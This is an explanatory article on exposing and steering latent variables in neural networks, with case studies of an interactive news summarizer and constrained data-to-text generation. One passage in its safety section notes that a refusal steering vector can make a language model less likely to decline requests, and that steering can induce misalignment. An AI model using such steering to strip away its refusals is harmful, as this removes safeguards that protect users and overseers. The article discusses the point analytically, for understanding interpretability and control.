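# User-steerable latent variables inside end-to-end neural networks

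## What it means to expose a decision inside a neural network

A neural network is a mathematical function with very many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts the parameters until the function turns example inputs into roughly the right outputs. Developers train an end-to-end network as one piece, from input to output, without specifying any steps in between. Developers have built translators, summarizers, image classifiers and driving systems this way.

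An end-to-end network still makes choices between input and output. The Turkish pronoun "o" covers both "he" and "she", so a network that translates "o bir doktor" into English has to choose one. An ordinary translator prints a single sentence without showing that there was a choice. *Visual Interaction with Deep Learning Models through Collaborative Semantic Inference* (Gehrmann, Strobelt et al., 2019) describes a change that Google made to its translation service for such cases. The service now treats gender as a separate variable. When the original leaves the gender open, it shows both translations, so the user can see the choice and make it.

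Without a variable of this kind, a user can either change the input and run the network again or edit the output by hand. Changing the input (rewording the sentence, cropping the photograph) is indirect, because the user has to guess which change will produce the desired choice inside the network, and the change may alter other things as well. Gehrmann and colleagues point out the problems with editing the output in summarization: a user who corrects a machine-written summary cannot then use the network to check the correction, and a user who gets a bad summary has to write a new one from scratch.

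### A lever with numbers on it

A latent variable, usually written z, is a quantity that appears in neither a model's input x nor its output y and represents a choice made in getting from one to the other. The idea is older than deep learning. *A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language* (Kim, Wiseman and Rush, 2018) traces it through decades of language processing, where researchers used latent variables to represent a document's topic or the matching of words between a sentence and its translation. Gehrmann and colleagues use the word "hook" for a latent variable that designers add to a network so that people can read and change it.

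With z in place, the probability of an output given an input becomes a sum over the values that z can take:

p(y | x) = Σ_z p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

The formula multiplies the probability of each value of z by the probability of the output given that value, then adds the products. Gehrmann and colleagues call the part that computes p(z | x) the hook network and the part that computes p(y | x, z) the prediction network. A system that writes text applies the formula once per word, with the words written so far as input alongside x. Both parts are still opaque neural networks, so the formula exposes the choice of z but not the reasons for it.

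Their illustration is a train approaching a junction, where a lever sends it left or right. Suppose that the train can end up at station A or station B, and that the tracks cross again further on, so that neither branch guarantees either station. For some input, the hook network gives "left" a probability of 0.7 and "right" 0.3. The prediction network gives A a probability of 0.9 if the lever points left and 0.2 if it points right. Forward inference, which runs from the input through the variable to the output, gives

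p(A | x) = 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.63 + 0.06 = 0.69

An ordinary network of the same quality would report 0.69 and nothing else.

Now the user overwrites the lever with "right". The probabilities 0.7 and 0.3 become 0 and 1, and the same formula gives station A a probability of 0.2 and raises station B's from 0.31 to 0.8. The input and the prediction network are the same as before, and only the value passed between the two parts has changed.

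Backward inference starts at the other end. Given that the train arrived at A, which way did the lever point? Bayes' rule divides the share of A's probability that came by the left branch by the whole of it:

p(left | x, A) = 0.63 / 0.69 ≈ 0.91

If the train had arrived at B, the probability of "left" would be 0.07 / 0.31, or about 0.23. A person can also write the output in place of the network, and backward inference then gives the setting of the variable that best accounts for it.

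This calculation is easy because the variable has only two values. Kim and colleagues explain that trying every value stays practical as long as there are not too many, though with a text-generating network each value requires another run over the text. When z is a list of continuous numbers, the sum becomes an integral that usually can't be computed exactly, so designers train an additional network to approximate the answer. A variable with a few distinct values is therefore convenient both for people to read and for computers to infer from the output.

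A user may want to influence the value of z without overwriting it. The usual way to do this is with a prior, a set of weights on the values of z that expresses the user's preference. In the simplest version, the system multiplies each of the hook network's probabilities by the user's weight and rescales the results to sum to one. If the hook network gives "left" 0.7 and "right" 0.3, and the user's weights are 0.2 and 0.8, the products are 0.14 and 0.24. These rescale to about 0.37 and 0.63, and the probability of A falls to about 0.46. The network's own estimate still affects the result. For an input where the hook network gives "left" a probability of 0.99, the same weights lower it only to about 0.96.

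A weight of zero rules a value out. If a variable has only two values, ruling one out amounts to overwriting the variable with the other. If it has three, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, ruling out the first leaves the hook network to divide the probability between the other two, at 0.6 and 0.4. Constraining a variable means ruling out or favouring some of its values and letting the model decide the rest. Gehrmann and colleagues use zero weights in their summarizer, where deselecting a sentence stops the network from copying its words.

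### How far an edit reaches

Overwriting the variable changes only one decision. When the next input arrives, the hook network computes its own probabilities again. Gehrmann and colleagues distinguish this from shaping the model itself, where users supply labels, further training updates the parameters, and every later output may change. Because an overwrite leaves the parameters unchanged, a mistaken one spoils only a single output, but a correct one doesn't fix a recurring error. A user who notices that a translation model keeps making doctors male can correct sentence after sentence without changing the model's tendency to do so.

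An edit may also fail to change the output. The formula above holds even for a variable that has no effect. Suppose the prediction network gave A a probability of 0.69 whichever way the lever pointed. The forward calculation would still come to 0.69, and a user could still see "left: 0.7" on a screen, but overwriting the lever would not change the prediction. In the original example, the lever has an effect because its two positions give A different probabilities, 0.9 and 0.2.

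One common reason for a weak lever is already visible in the formula. The prediction network receives x as well as z, so information can travel from the input to the output without passing through the variable. A designer can close that route and compute the output from z alone, at the price of losing whatever z leaves out. Many designs compromise with a side channel, a path that carries extra information around the exposed variables. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, write such designs as one family. With s for the content of the side channel, their formula becomes

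p(y | x) = Σ_{z,s} p(z | x) · p(s | x) · p(y | z, s)

Here z holds variables with human meanings, and the side channel s is typically a list of numbers without such meanings. At the extreme, s contains the answer and the prediction network ignores z. Debot and Marra found that networks trained only for accuracy relied heavily on the side channel even in a task (adding two handwritten digits) where the named variables contained all the information needed. When they penalized this reliance during training, the networks responded more strongly to users' edits. In the 2025 design described in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, correcting a named variable leaves the side channel at its old value, so the prediction network receives both the correction and the uncorrected information.

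### Where the variable comes from

Designers can train a variable with labels. People might mark whether the wing is blue in each training photograph of a bird, and the designer then trains part of the network to predict those marks. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), the standard example, describes image classifiers that first predict named concepts and then compute the answer from them. Labels make the variable's intended meaning clear from the start, but someone has to think of the right concepts in advance and label the training data. Debot and Marra note that models that handle both images and text can now do the labelling.

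A designer can instead leave the variable unlabelled, fix only the number of values (ten, say), and let training find a division of the data that helps predict the outputs. Kim and colleagues describe the result as a clustering, in which sentences that share a value of z belong to one group. People then look through the groups and try to name them. This avoids labelling, but the groups may not match any distinction a user would care about. *Posterior Control of Blackbox Generation* (2020) uses weak supervision, which means rough hints instead of full labels, to push the internal states of a text generator towards meanings people can recognize.

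The remaining possibility is to look for the variable inside a finished network. As a network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations, which change with the input while the network's parameters stay fixed. In a transformer, the type of network behind ChatGPT and Claude, each layer reads from a shared list of activations and adds its results to it. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), reports that individual units often respond to several unrelated concepts, so a concept such as "doctor" or "female" may not have its own number in that list. Researchers therefore look for patterns across many numbers at once, often a direction in the space of activations.

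The usual instrument for finding such a pattern is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from the activations. They collect inputs with a known property, record the activations that these inputs produce, and fit the classifier to the pairs. The network itself stays as it was. *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) turns the probe into a control in three steps:

1. Train a probe that maps the activations of some middle layer to concepts.
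2. Given the concept values that the user wants, search for activations close to the original ones from which the probe reads those values.
3. Feed the edited activations into the remaining layers and compute a new output.

The layers before the edit then serve as the hook network, and the layers after it serve as the prediction network, although nobody trained them for these roles.

A steering vector is a simpler tool for the same purpose. Researchers average the activations from examples that show some behaviour, average those from examples that do not, and subtract the second average from the first to get a vector v. While the network runs, they replace its activations h with h + αv, where α is a chosen strength. The network's parameters do not change, and the steering ends when they stop adding the vector.

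### Reading a variable and controlling it

A variable trained into a network has a designed route to the output, but one found after training may have no route at all. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) explains that a successful probe shows a correlation between activations and a property, but not whether the network uses that property in its predictions. The activations may contain information from earlier processing that no later layer uses. Because there are so many activations, a probe can also rely on something that merely tends to accompany the property.

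In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026) measured the gap between what a probe can read from a model and what affects the model's output. They took a probe that reads truthfulness from Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, one of Google's open language models, used a decomposition tool to split the model's activations into separate features, and removed features in groups of equal size. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model flipped the model's output in up to 27% of cases, compared with 6% for features that mattered only to the probe and 1% for features picked at random. Removing the probe-only features did change the probe's reading.

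*Representation Without Control* (2026) reports a starker case, also with a Gemma model. One could read from the activations whether an earlier gain or loss had been realized, even on prompts outside the set used to find the direction. But pushing the activations along that direction did not reliably change the risks the model took. Reading a property accurately is therefore not enough to show that one can control it. The study tested only one property in one model, with numerical outputs, so it cannot show how common such failures are.

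The gap between reading a variable and steering it can narrow. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) restricted probes to the directions in activation space that most influence later layers. Steering improved by a median of 118% for Gemma models and 17% for Llama models, while the probes' median accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. Even a vector that works on average can have a weaker effect, no effect or the opposite effect on some inputs, according to earlier work cited in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026).

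The only sure test of control is to change the variable and look at the output. This test does not apply to a heat map of the parts of a photograph a classifier responded to, because the map gives the user no variable to change.

### Accuracy, usability and safety

Whether a decision is worth exposing depends on how much accuracy the network loses as a result, whether people can use the control, and how the control affects safety.

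The accuracy problem follows from the formula, because if everything has to pass through z, the output can only be as good as the information in z allows. Barez and colleagues write that networks built around named concepts lose accuracy when the concepts are not expressive enough, and that newer designs recover it by letting through information that people cannot interpret. Gehrmann and colleagues warn that each additional hook makes training harder and may degrade performance, but they report that the hook in their own summarizer improved its automatic summaries.

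A variable can fully control the output and still not help the user. To be usable, it has to match the way the user already thinks about the task, and there must not be too many such variables. Gehrmann and colleagues leave open how many hooks a person can handle and use only one kind in their prototype. They also rule out classes of use such as processing at massive scale, which leaves no time for a person to intervene, and face recognition for unlocking a telephone, which produces nothing for user and model to work on together. The user can also choose wrongly, and the network will still compute the result. If "left" was the correct position of the lever, a user who sets it to "right" cuts the probability of A from 0.9 to 0.2.

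Exposing a decision can improve safety by letting a person catch a bad one before it becomes an output, and Gehrmann and colleagues expect safety-critical work to be one of the main applications. But anyone with access to the control can use it. Barez and colleagues describe a steering vector for refusal that can make a language model more or less likely to decline requests, and the second use removes a safeguard. Steering can also have unintended effects, such as the one named in the title of *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*. Users may trust a readable variable more than they should if a side channel carries a lot of information around it. A list of named variables also covers only the dangers that somebody thought to name, so Barez and colleagues suggest that methods that discover what a network has learned may work better for unknown failures than concepts fixed in advance.

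## A summarizer that lets users choose what it may copy

Gehrmann and colleagues built the program CSI:Summarization to try out a hook on a real task, in which a person and a neural network summarize a news article together. CSI stands for collaborative semantic inference, their name for designing a network and its interface together so that users can influence the network's decisions by acting on things they already understand. In a summarizer, those things are the article's sentences.

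The framework distinguishes three levels of integration between a network and an interface. In passive observation, the screen shows fixed information, such as a heat map over the input. In interactive observation, users can change the input or inspect internal values and see what happens, but their influence runs only forward, from input to output. In interactive collaboration, users can also change an intermediate decision or the output, and the network continues from that change. The authors sorted existing tools by level and could name only one, the image editor GANPaint, that let users shape single decisions collaboratively.

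### Copying and generating

The underlying summarizer is a sequence-to-sequence network. Its encoder turns each word of the article into a list of numbers, and its decoder writes the summary one word at a time. At each step, an attention mechanism assigns a weight to each word of the article, with all the weights summing to one. The weights show roughly which part of the article the decoder is using.

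News summaries reuse much of the article's wording, so designers add a copy mechanism. Before each word, the network computes the probability of copying a word from the article and the probability of generating one from a fixed vocabulary. If it copies, the attention weights serve as the probabilities of the article's words, and a word that occurs several times gets the sum of its weights. The probability of the next word is then

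p(word) = p(copy) · p(word | copy) + p(generate) · p(word | generate)

where every term also depends on the article and on the summary so far. This is the train-lever formula again, with the copy switch as the latent variable.

The switch would make a poor hook because the network sets it afresh for every word, and people don't plan summaries word by word. *Bottom-Up Abstractive Summarization* (Gehrmann, Deng and Rush, 2018) cites studies in which people first selected the important phrases and then paraphrased them. A copying network has no such planning stage and tends to copy whole sentences. In the paper's baseline network, over half of the copied words belonged to runs of more than ten words, compared with 10% in summaries written by people.

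### A tag on every word

The hook supplies the missing planning stage. Each word of the article gets a binary tag, and the summarizer may copy the word only if its tag is 1. A hook network predicts the tags from the article, and the prediction network writes the summary under these restrictions.

Nobody had labelled articles with such tags, so Gehrmann, Deng and Rush derived them from existing pairs of articles and summaries. They gave a word in the article the tag 1 if it belonged to the longest run of words that the article and its summary shared at that point. If a run occurred more than once in the article, they tagged only the first occurrence. They then trained a tagger, a recurrent network that reads the article in both directions, to predict these tags from the article alone. It found over 60% of the words it should have tagged, and over half of the words it tagged were correct.

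The tagger and the summarizer are trained separately, and the system combines them only when it writes a summary. The tagger estimates the probability that each word of the article belongs in the summary. If the probability is below a threshold (between 0.1 and 0.2, depending on the model), the system sets the copy attention on that word to zero and rescales the remaining attention. Because the threshold is low, this mask removes only words that the tagger rates as quite unlikely to belong in a summary.

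In one of the paper's examples, the network summarized an article about Angela Merkel's Easter holiday. Without the mask, it copied a sentence that included the name and profession of Merkel's husband. When the mask barred those words and the word "annual" before "easter trip", the new summary sentence left them out.

The usual automatic measure for summaries is ROUGE, which counts overlaps with a summary written by a person. ROUGE-1 counts single words, ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L measures the length of the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order. Gehrmann, Deng and Rush tested the system on articles from CNN and the Daily Mail and on articles from the New York Times.

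| Articles | Tags | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail | without | 39.12 | 17.35 | 36.12 |
| CNN and Daily Mail | with | 41.22 | 18.68 | 38.34 |
| New York Times | without | 45.13 | 30.13 | 39.67 |
| New York Times | with | 47.38 | 31.23 | 41.81 |

The gain of about two points matters because it lifts the summarizer above a crude baseline. Taking the first three sentences of a CNN or Daily Mail article scores 40.1 on ROUGE-1, which is higher than the summarizer's score without tags but lower than its score with them. The tagger also needs little data. A summarizer trained on CNN and Daily Mail articles scored 25.63 on ROUGE-1 when applied to the New York Times, and adding a tagger trained on only 1,000 New York Times sentences raised the score to 30.62.

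Three attempts to train content selection together with the summarizer all scored below 39 on ROUGE-1 for the CNN and Daily Mail articles. The hook improved the summaries only when it was a separate part attached after training. *Multi-stage Pretraining for Abstractive Summarization*, a 2019 paper, later used the same kind of mask with a tagger built on BERT, a pretrained language network, so the tagger can also be replaced.

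All these scores come from fully automatic runs. They measure how well the tagger's choices reproduce a reference summary and don't cover summaries whose content a user has chosen.

### What deselecting a sentence does

When a user deselects a sentence in CSI:Summarization, the program sets the prior to zero for the tags of every word in that sentence, so the hook network can no longer mark those words as important.

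Users can prevent the model from copying from a sentence by deselecting it, but they can't force it to copy by selecting one, because the hook network's own estimates still apply. With the thresholds of the 2018 paper, a word with a tag probability of 0.05 still can't be copied even if the user has selected its sentence.

Nor does deselecting a sentence guarantee that its words stay out of the summary. Suppose that the network is about to copy with probability 0.8 and to generate with probability 0.2. Its copy attention is 0.5 on "nasa", 0.3 on "scientists" and 0.2 on "water", and its vocabulary gives "nasa" a probability of 0.1. The word's total probability is

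0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.42

If the user bars "nasa", the copy attention on the other two words rescales to 0.6 and 0.4, and the total for "nasa" becomes

0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02

A word barred from copying is unlikely to appear in the summary, but it still can. Gehrmann, Deng and Rush report that when the mask interrupted a long copied run, the network quite often generated the barred word anyway, and quite often used a different word. An unusual surname outside their 50,000-word vocabulary could enter a summary only by copying. Each tag also applies to only one occurrence of a word, so the network may still copy the same word from a sentence that the user has left selected.

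The encoder reads the whole article, including the deselected sentences, so their content can bypass the tags and influence the summary. This side channel is harmless if the user only wants a different emphasis, but a user who deselects a confidential passage has no assurance that its content will stay out of the summary. In the paper's experiments, summarizers trained on the tagger's selections alone, without the full text, performed drastically worse.

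### From the summary back to the article

Backward inference for the train lever took a single division because the lever had only two positions. A 400-word article has 400 tags, with 2^400 possible combinations, too many to try. Gehrmann and colleagues therefore trained a separate network, the backward model, which takes an article and a summary and estimates which of the article's words the summary used.

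The backward model represents every word in both texts as a list of numbers that reflects its context. For each article word x_i it computes attention weights a_k over the summary words y_k and adds the summary words up according to their weights:

c_i = Σ_k a_k · y_k

The result, c_i, describes the part of the summary most relevant to that article word. Two more layers compare x_i with c_i and return the probability that the summary used the word. The calculation needs only the summary's text from the summarizer, so it works equally well on a summary that the user has written or altered.

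The interface underlines in red the article words that the backward model identifies in the summary. These underlines are a second network's estimate rather than a record of what the summarizer did, and the summarizer plays no part in writing sentences the user types. For generated sentences, the interface also draws grey ribbons from the summary to the article, based on the summarizer's attention.

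Many current tools make the user do this matching. According to *Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification* (2026), tools built on large language models typically show a summary with a separate list of sources, and users check a claim by following its citation back to the source.

### An editing session

The 2019 paper demonstrates the program through an invented user, Anna, who wants to summarize a CNN article about water on Mars. Blue marks text the summarizer may copy, and red marks text the summary already covers.

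1. Anna reads the article, selects all of it and requests three sentences. The summarizer writes them, and the backward model underlines their sources. She sees that one long sentence of the article has become two sentences in the summary.
2. She likes the focus but wants more detail. She clicks a button that restricts the blue selection to the words underlined in red, then requests a fourth sentence. It concerns the loss of water and atmosphere over billions of years.
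3. She doesn't like the new sentence and deletes it. The display shows her which sentence of the article influenced it most, so she deselects that one and asks again. This time she gets a sentence about the water in the polar ice caps, and keeps it.
4. She types "the water is" followed by an ellipsis, and the summarizer completes the sentence. She corrects the tense of the verb, and the backward model updates the red underlines.
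5. She selects a sentence about the depth of the ancient ocean that the summary has not yet used, and requests one more sentence. The result repeats the source almost word for word, and she deletes a repeated "nasa scientists say".
6. She checks how many sentences of the article now have a red border and accepts her six-sentence summary.

In step 3, Anna finds what caused a bad sentence and removes the cause before asking again. With an ordinary summarizer, she could have deleted the sentence but could not have kept the next request from producing it again.

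The session also shows that the hook controls little beyond the choice of material. The selection was right in steps 4 and 5, but both sentences still needed careful checking. The completed sentence in step 4 begins "the water is very likely wet for a longer period of time", which is nonsense, and Anna corrects only its tense. In step 5, the summarizer attributes the claim about the ocean's depth to "nasa scientists", while the article attributes it to one named scientist.

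Anna's choices apply only to this one summary. *Generative AI Steering and Human Authoring* (2026) describes a more recent research tool that stores users' corrections to summaries of their saved search results and reapplies them whenever it regenerates the summary. Users don't have to repeat their corrections, but mistaken corrections also persist.

### Designing the model and the screen together

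Gehrmann and colleagues describe the development as a continuous negotiation between people who build networks and people who design interfaces. Their first backward model had good accuracy, and the team saw that users learned little from its markings only after displaying them on the screen. The markings matched people's intuition only after the team trained another model with much higher performance.

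The interface also went through several versions. The program has to track the text selected for the last request, the text the backward model marked, and the text selected for the next request. At first, each had its own view. In internal tests, users found only a combined view useful, because it spared them from switching back and forth. The designers therefore put the blue and red markings on the same text.

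The designers also had to limit what users could request. When the summarizer could write at any length, the results were often unreasonable because its training data contained few summaries longer than three sentences. Users also had more control when they added to a short suggestion than when they repaired a long one. The final version therefore writes a short opening and then adds one sentence at a time.

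The summarizer writes only when the user presses a button or types an ellipsis, since an unrequested change to the text could confuse them. The backward model runs automatically after every edit, which is safe because it changes only the markings.

Gehrmann and colleagues used a single hook because they worried that more would make the model harder to train and overwhelm the user. The failed attempts at joint training in 2018 support the first concern, since even one kind of hook was hard to build into the network's training. Their prototype provides no evidence on the second, because they never compared it with a version that had more hooks.

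What counts as one hook also depends on the interface. CSI:Summarization has a tag for every word of the article, so it has hundreds of variables if each tag is counted separately. Users can manage them because the tags all mean the same thing and one click sets the tags for a whole sentence. A few variables with different meanings could well be harder to manage.

The paper also warns that such a tool may introduce bias by guiding users towards what the model has learned. The 2018 experiments suggest that this summarizer would favor the start of an article. When Gehrmann, Deng and Rush let the tagger pick the three best sentences of each article, only 7.1% of its picks came from outside the first three. This is sensible for an automatic summarizer, because journalists usually put the main news first. But the tool will tend to pass over a detail in the tenth paragraph, and a user who needs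 that detail has to know it is there to select it.

### What people do with interactive summarizers

Gehrmann and colleagues' evidence for CSI:Summarization is Anna's session and the internal tests. They did not run a controlled user study, so their work doesn't show whether the hook saves people time or improves summaries. They write that measuring efficiency and accuracy would not be enough, because those measures could miss the bias they warn about. Later studies of other summarizers provide some of the missing evidence.

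Post-editing, where a person corrects a finished machine summary by hand, is the natural comparison. In *An Exploration of Post-Editing Effectiveness in Text Summarization*, Lai, Smith-Renner and colleagues (2022) had 72 people summarize news articles or Reddit posts, either from scratch or by editing a summary written by a machine or a person. Separate raters then judged the quality of the results. The edited news summaries were not significantly different from those written from scratch, but the edited Reddit summaries were worse. Some participants noticed that they relied too much on the summary they were given, and one said it had kept them from working out the main points for themselves. A poor suggestion can thus narrow what people write even when they are free to change every word.

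For *Mapping the Design Space of Human-AI Interaction in Text Summarization* (2022), Cheng, Smith-Renner and colleagues interviewed 16 people who had tried five mock-up tools. One let users highlight the passages that the summary should contain and set its length and style. Most participants appreciated this control, and experimenting with the settings helped them trust the result. Some complained that they could not edit the final text, which CSI:Summarization allows. With the post-editing mock-up, one participant wanted to see which parts of the article the summary had emphasized, much as the red underlines show. The researchers wrote all the "machine" output themselves, so we can learn from the interviews what people want from such tools but not how they deal with a real model's errors.

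*SummHelper* (Slobodkin, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) is the closest successor with user tests. It divides the work into the same two stages, selecting content and writing it up. The program suggests the 30% of sentences it rates most important, and the user accepts, rejects or changes the suggestions and highlights other passages. A language model then writes a summary from the highlights, and the user can edit the summary next to the source text.

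A highlight in SummHelper tells the model what it must include, while a selection in CSI:Summarization only permits the model to copy it. *Controlled Text Reduction* (Slobodkin, Roit and colleagues, 2022) defined a task where the summary must contain all of the highlighted content and nothing else, and SummHelper's language model comes from research on this task. The model has only learned from examples to follow the highlights, and no mask enforces them, so the interface prompts users to check the summary for missing highlights and for content they had not selected. In the first test, six users rated the coverage of their highlights at 4.7 out of 5 and the model's adherence to them at 4.2.

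For a second test, Slobodkin and colleagues had six other people summarize one article with SummHelper and another by post-editing an automatic summary. SummHelper took longer, averaging 11.1 minutes compared with 7.0 for post-editing. The participants strongly preferred it for controlling what went into the summary and were more confident in the result. When post-editing, they typically skimmed the article and accepted the automatic summary with few changes, whereas with SummHelper they examined each suggestion and often kept only part of it.

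This is weak evidence against the worry that suggestions will steer users, at least when people have to decide on content before they see any finished prose. Six people took part, the two conditions used different summarization models, and only SummHelper showed which parts of the article each summary sentence came from. No independent raters compared the summaries, so it is unclear whether the additional four minutes made them better.

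Interactive tools can make editing faster. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Interactive Editing for Text Summarization*, tested a tool in which users delete an unsatisfactory part of a draft and choose among three replacements that fit the surrounding text. With three annotators and 120 documents, average editing time fell by 29% compared with unaided editing, and the average rating of the finished summaries rose from 4.61 to 5.52 out of 7. The annotators also did the rating, but never on documents they had edited.

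Xie and colleagues' tool starts from a complete draft and speeds up its repair. It has no variable that represents the choice of content. SummHelper's users spend time before there is a draft, reading the article and choosing its important parts. Participants said that this helped them understand the text.

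## A data-to-text generator with states that users can constrain

Data-to-text generation means turning structured data into prose. A system that describes restaurants, for instance, might receive this record:

name: Rosa; food: Italian; price: cheap

A data-to-text generator could write "Rosa serves Italian food at cheap prices" or "Rosa serves cheap Italian food", or leave the price out. Like a summarizer, it has to choose what to mention and in what order. The summarizer's designers could derive labels for their copy tags from existing summaries, but researchers in data-to-text generation have tried to expose these choices with unlabelled variables.

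Hand-written programs traditionally made the choices in separate steps, which developers could inspect and change. An encoder-decoder network makes them all as it writes, so its mistakes are hard to trace. *Learning Neural Templates for Text Generation* (Wiseman, Shieber and Rush, 2018) quotes a network's description of the scientist Frederick Parker-Rhodes, which ends with "mathematics at the university of uk". The record listed the UK as his residence and mentioned no university. The network may have invented a place of study or garbled the country, and the output doesn't show which.

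### Templates learned from sentences

Wiseman and colleagues replaced the usual decoder with a hidden semi-Markov model, which writes a sentence in segments of one to four words. Before each segment, the model picks one of a fixed number of states. A recurrent network then writes the segment for that state, using words from its vocabulary or copying them from the record. "Markov" means that the choice of a state depends only on the previous state and the record, and "semi" means that a state can last for several words. Leaving aside a fixed factor for segment lengths, a sentence with segments s_1 to s_n and states z_1 to z_n has the probability

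p(s, z | x) = Π_k p(z_k | z_{k−1}, x) · p(s_k | z_k, x)

The segments and states aren't marked in the training sentences, so training adds up the probabilities of all the ways the model could have produced each sentence and adjusts the parameters to raise the total. With ten states, the four words "Rosa serves Italian food" allow 13,310 combinations of segments and states, and one of the restaurant models had 275 states. A standard algorithm computes the sum without listing the combinations. The researchers added the restriction that a segment may not split a phrase from the record, such as "coffee shop".

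After training, they computed the most probable segmentation of each training sentence and collected the 100 most common sequences of states. Each sequence works as a template. A user can pick one, and the model searches for the best words to fill it. The table shows the first nine states of one template, with the words each state produced for two restaurants.

| State | First restaurant | Second restaurant |
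|---|---|---|
| 55 | The Golden Palace | Travellers Rest Beefeater |
| 59 | is a | is a |
| 12 | coffee shop | restaurant |
| 3 | providing | providing |
| 50 | Indian | riverside |
| 1 | food | food |
| 17 | in the | and has a |
| 26 | £20-25 | 3 out of 5 |
| 16 | price range | customer rating |

From the first restaurant, a reader would probably name state 50 "type of food" and state 26 "price". The second restaurant's record has neither field, so the model filled those slots with a location and a rating, and produced "riverside food". A user who had picked this template to mention the price would have got a rating instead.

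Wiseman and colleagues measured how consistently each state corresponded to a single field. For each state that mostly produces words from the record, they calculated the share of its words that come from its most frequent field. The average was 81.7% for restaurants but only 37.5% for Wikipedia biographies, where 135 states had to cover about 1,700 kinds of field.

### Why a network may ignore its states

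In the basic version of the template model, the network generates each segment without access to the words in the other segments, so it has to rely on the states. An ordinary decoder produces better prose because it uses every earlier word, but it often doesn't need the states.

Kim and colleagues explain how training encourages this. Designers usually train an inference network q(z | x, y) for backward inference alongside the generator. In simplified form, training maximizes

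E_q[log p(y | x, z)] − KL[q(z | x, y) ‖ p(z | x)]

The first term rewards the generator for predicting the sentence with the help of the states. The second is a penalty that grows as the states inferred from the sentence diverge from those the generator predicts without it. If the decoder can predict the words equally well without the states, using them doesn't improve the first term, and training can reduce the penalty to zero by making the states carry no information about the sentence. Researchers call this posterior collapse. According to *Lagging Inference Networks and Posterior Collapse in Variational Autoencoders* (2019), it often happens when the generator is an LSTM, a common type of recurrent network.

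In *Posterior Control of Blackbox Generation*, Xiang Lisa Li and Alexander Rush keep the ordinary decoder and have it choose a state before each word. To counter collapse, they phase in the cost of using the states gradually. To give the states meanings, they reserve one state for each field and add a simple rule: if a phrase in a training sentence exactly repeats a field's value, it should probably have that field's state. Three penalties on the inference network express the rule:

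- **Inclusion** is one minus the probability that a matching phrase gets the field's state.
- **Exclusion** is the probability that a phrase gets the state of a field it does not match.
- **Coverage** is the gap between the expected number of uses of the state and one, if the record contains the field.

Suppose the inference network assigns the food state to "Italian" with probability 0.7 and to "serves" with probability 0.1. The penalties are 0.3 for inclusion, 0.1 for exclusion and |0.8 − 1| = 0.2 for coverage. Training multiplies their sum by a chosen weight and subtracts the result from the objective. The network can still break the rule where the rest of the sentence supports another reading.

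With this flexibility, the model scored 72.9 on the restaurant validation data using BLEU, a measure from 0 to 100 of the short runs of words a text shares with human reference texts. A version that treated every match as a certain label scored 69.4. Judging from individual outputs, Li and Rush think fixed labels cause errors when two fields have the same value.

A version without the rules scored 69.1, but its states had not collapsed. The loss term, which would be near zero if they had, was 19.8 without the rules and 12.8 with them. In this experiment, the network used its states even without the rules, and the rules tied those states to fields that a user could recognize. The rules work only where the wording matches exactly, so they provide no hint when a sentence has "cheap" and the record has a price in dollars.

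### What the states cost and what they control

These are the BLEU scores on test data.

| System | Restaurants | Biographies |
|---|---|---|
| Neural templates, with access to earlier segments | 59.8 | 34.8 |
| Encoder-decoder without states | 66.3 | 43.7 |
| Posterior control | 67.1 | 44.7 |

Neural templates scored more than six BLEU points below the encoder-decoder on restaurants and almost nine below it on biographies. Posterior control scored about a point above the encoder-decoder, though I would not read much into that lead. On NIST, a related measure, it scored slightly lower than the encoder-decoder on restaurants (8.52 against 8.55). A more specialized system without states reached 68.6 BLEU.

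Li and Rush also measured how well the states matched the record. On restaurants, all the words produced under a field's state came from that field, the states covered every field, and the output reproduced 96.9% of the words in the record. These figures leave out the "family friendly" field, whose value, yes or no, never appears literally in a sentence. With fixed labels, the states covered only 83.3% of the fields. On biographies, 83% of the words produced under a field's state matched it. An encoder-decoder without states can't be scored this way, so there is no direct comparison of control with an unconstrained generator.

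Even when states closely match fields, the model can produce a false sentence if a user imposes an order on the states. Li and Rush imposed eight different state sequences to generate text from the record of a coffee shop called Clowns, near Clare Hall. Most of the results were accurate, but one began "Clare Hall is a 5 star coffee shop near to Clowns", which swaps the shop and its landmark.

### Putting the price before the food

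Strobelt, Kinley and colleagues (2021), in *GenNI*, describe a system whose users write constraints on the states as regular expressions, a notation for patterns in sequences. Let N, F and P be the states for name, food and price, and O the state for all other words. The requirement that a sentence mention the price before the food becomes

`(N|O)* P .* F .*`

The bar means "or", the asterisk means "any number of times", and the dot stands for any state. Only name states and other states may come before the first price state, and a food state has to follow at some point. While writing, the system keeps track of how much of the pattern it has completed:

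| Mentioned so far | States allowed next | May the sentence end? |
|---|---|---|
| neither | N, O, P | no |
| price | N, O, P, F | no |
| price and food | N, O, P, F | yes |

Suppose the model has written "Rosa serves". For the next state, it gives food a probability of 0.6, price 0.3 and other 0.1. The most likely word is "Italian" under food (0.9), "cheap" under price (0.8) and "a" under other (0.5). Multiplying the state and word probabilities gives 0.54 for "Italian", 0.24 for "cheap" and 0.05 for "a", so without a constraint the next word would most likely be "Italian". The constraint forbids the food state here, so the model writes "cheap" instead. The food state is then allowed, and the sentence can't end until it appears. The result is "Rosa serves cheap Italian food".

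The real search works the same way but keeps track of several partial sentences, because the best next word doesn't always lead to the best sentence. The search guarantees the order of the states, but the order of the facts also depends on which words the network tends to generate under each state. If it generated "Italian" under state O, the constraint would allow the word to appear before the price.

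### Testing a constraint on many records

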